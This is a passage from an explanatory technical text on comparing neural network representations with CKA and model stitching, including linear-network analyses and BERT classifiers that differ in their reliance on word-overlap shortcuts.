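A ranking is also easier to interpret than a single value. If a developer compares two networks and gets a CKA of 0.7, there is no general threshold for deciding whether they use the same cue. The developer would need other networks with known cues, or at least several copies trained with different seeds, to find out what values are normal.

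### The same function with different representations

Stitching can make networks with different cues look alike. The opposite error is also possible, because networks can compute the same function with very different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes

y = W₂W₁x

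where the hidden representation of x is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation but leaves the output the same, since Q⁻¹Q cancels. CKA ignores Q if it is only a rotation, but a general Q can also stretch some directions more than others, which changes the similarities between inputs.

CKA can be close to zero even when two networks give the same output on every input. Suppose one bird classifier has a single hidden unit that outputs the shape s. Another has one unit that outputs s and one that outputs 10b, where b is the background, but the weight from the background unit to the output is zero. Both classifiers therefore answer s whatever the background. On pictures with random backgrounds, CKA between their hidden layers is 1/√(1 + 100²), or about 0.01.

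CKA can also be high when the functions differ. Suppose both classifiers have the same hidden units for s and b, but one uses only s for its answer and the other uses only b. Their hidden layers are identical, so CKA is 1 on any set of pictures, including pictures with random backgrounds. The last layer's weights determine which cue each network follows, and a comparison of hidden layers leaves them out. Comparing the networks' answers on pictures with random backgrounds does detect the difference.

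Braun and colleagues describe all the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly and sort them by what they minimise. If the weights only have to fit the data, the hidden layer can arrange the training examples in almost any pattern, including the outline of an elephant in one demonstration. Minimising the size of the network's overall function, the product W₂W₁, leaves the same freedom. But if the hidden activity and the output weights are as small as possible, or if both sets of weights are, the task fixes the similarities between examples. The representations in those solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA ignores.

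They then simulated networks that drifted at random through the perfect solutions. The correlation between two networks' similarity tables rose and fell unpredictably when their representations were free, whether or not the networks computed the same function. It stayed constant for networks of the constrained kinds, but two networks that had minimised different quantities did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function.

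It matters, then, whether real networks end up with constrained representations. Braun and colleagues show that neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the input forces them to, but resistance to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where X holds the P training inputs and c doesn't depend on the weights chosen. The loss is smallest when the hidden activity and output weights are as small as possible, which is one of the conditions that fix the similarities. In the bird example, the unused background unit carries ten times the signal of the shape unit. If every output weight has independent noise of the same size, this unit adds 100 times as much variance to the output as the shape unit does.

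The proofs cover linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found that hidden activity could also vary without changing the answers in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activity on 1,024 pictures into an image of two elephants without changing any of its answers on the training set. They also added units with no outgoing weight, as in the bird example, and copied existing units while halving their outgoing weights, both of which preserved the network's function exactly. Most of the altered networks were more sensitive to noise in the weights than the original.

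Such networks are artificial, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like them. The digit network started training from small weights, and its representation reflected the task before the alteration. This may be why CKA did so well on the ResNets with coloured dots. But the results mean that a low CKA can't prove that two networks rely on different features, so an experimenter who finds one still has to check the networks' answers.

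### Where the BERT classifiers diverge

Comparing representations can show where in a network a difference lies, which testing the answers alone cannot do. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compares representations from 20 of the 100 BERT classifiers that differed in their reliance on word overlap, using the ten that scored best on the HANS overlap cases and the ten that scored worst.

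Brown and colleagues stitched these classifiers together in pairs without a trained layer in between. This is possible because the classifiers' shared pretraining probably left their units in matching order. Stitching them directly also avoids the main problem in Smith and colleagues' experiments, since there is no T to learn a new translation. The 20 classifiers gave 190 pairs, 90 within the two groups and 100 between them. Brown and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences.

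When the front network supplied only early layers, the combination lost almost no accuracy, whichever groups the two classifiers came from. When it supplied more than three quarters of the layers, pairs from different groups lost a significant amount of accuracy, while pairs from the same group still lost almost none. CKA separated the groups in the same late layers. (The paper's text has CKA as higher between the groups than within them, which would make the groups more alike by its own definition, so the wording is probably reversed.)

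Brown and colleagues conclude that all the classifiers build generally useful features in their early layers and come to rely on word overlap or grammar only in the last layers. A developer could use this finding to decide which layers to retrain. The pattern may be specific to these classifiers, which shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. The study of shortcut localisation described earlier found no single layer responsible for shortcuts in vision models.

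The stitched classifiers lost accuracy on ordinary sentences, so the experiment shows where the representations become incompatible, but it doesn't directly show where the reliance on overlap arises. Testing the stitched classifiers on HANS would show this more directly. If a classifier with early layers from the worst group and late layers from the best group did well on the overlap cases, the difference would come from the late layers. If it did badly, the early layers would also matter, even though they cause no loss on ordinary sentences.

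The comparison used no HANS sentences, so stitching and CKA can detect a difference between classifiers on ordinary data alone. The convexity gap, measured on the straight path between two classifiers' weights, also requires only ordinary data. But Brown and colleagues formed the groups from the classifiers with the highest and lowest HANS scores, and did not test whether stitching or CKA could sort all 100 classifiers without those scores. Even if either could, someone would still have to alter the sentences to learn that the groups differed in their use of word overlap.

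### Cues that a network stores but does not use

The two bird classifiers that both answer s are identical in every test with altered pictures, but one of them also stores the background. This can matter when a developer retrains them. Suppose the developer gives both a new last layer, with all its weights at zero, and trains only that layer on pictures in which shape and background match. With squared error as the loss, gradient descent gives the classifier that stores only the shape an output of s, as before. For the other classifier, it settles on weights of 1/101 for the shape unit and 10/101 for the background unit, so the output is

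(s + 100b) / 101

This classifier now follows the background almost completely, because the background signal is stronger and so easier to use. The earlier test could not have revealed this, since the old last layer did not use the background. A CKA of 0.01 on pictures with random backgrounds would have shown that the hidden layers differed, but not that the background was the reason.

To test whether each network stores the background, the experimenter can train a new last layer to predict it from the network's hidden layer, using pictures with random backgrounds. In the bird example, the new layer succeeds for the classifier that stores the background and does no better than chance for the other. Like the four test sets, this method requires a specific cue to look for. It measures whether the network has kept the information, while the test sets measure whether the network's answers depend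 on it.
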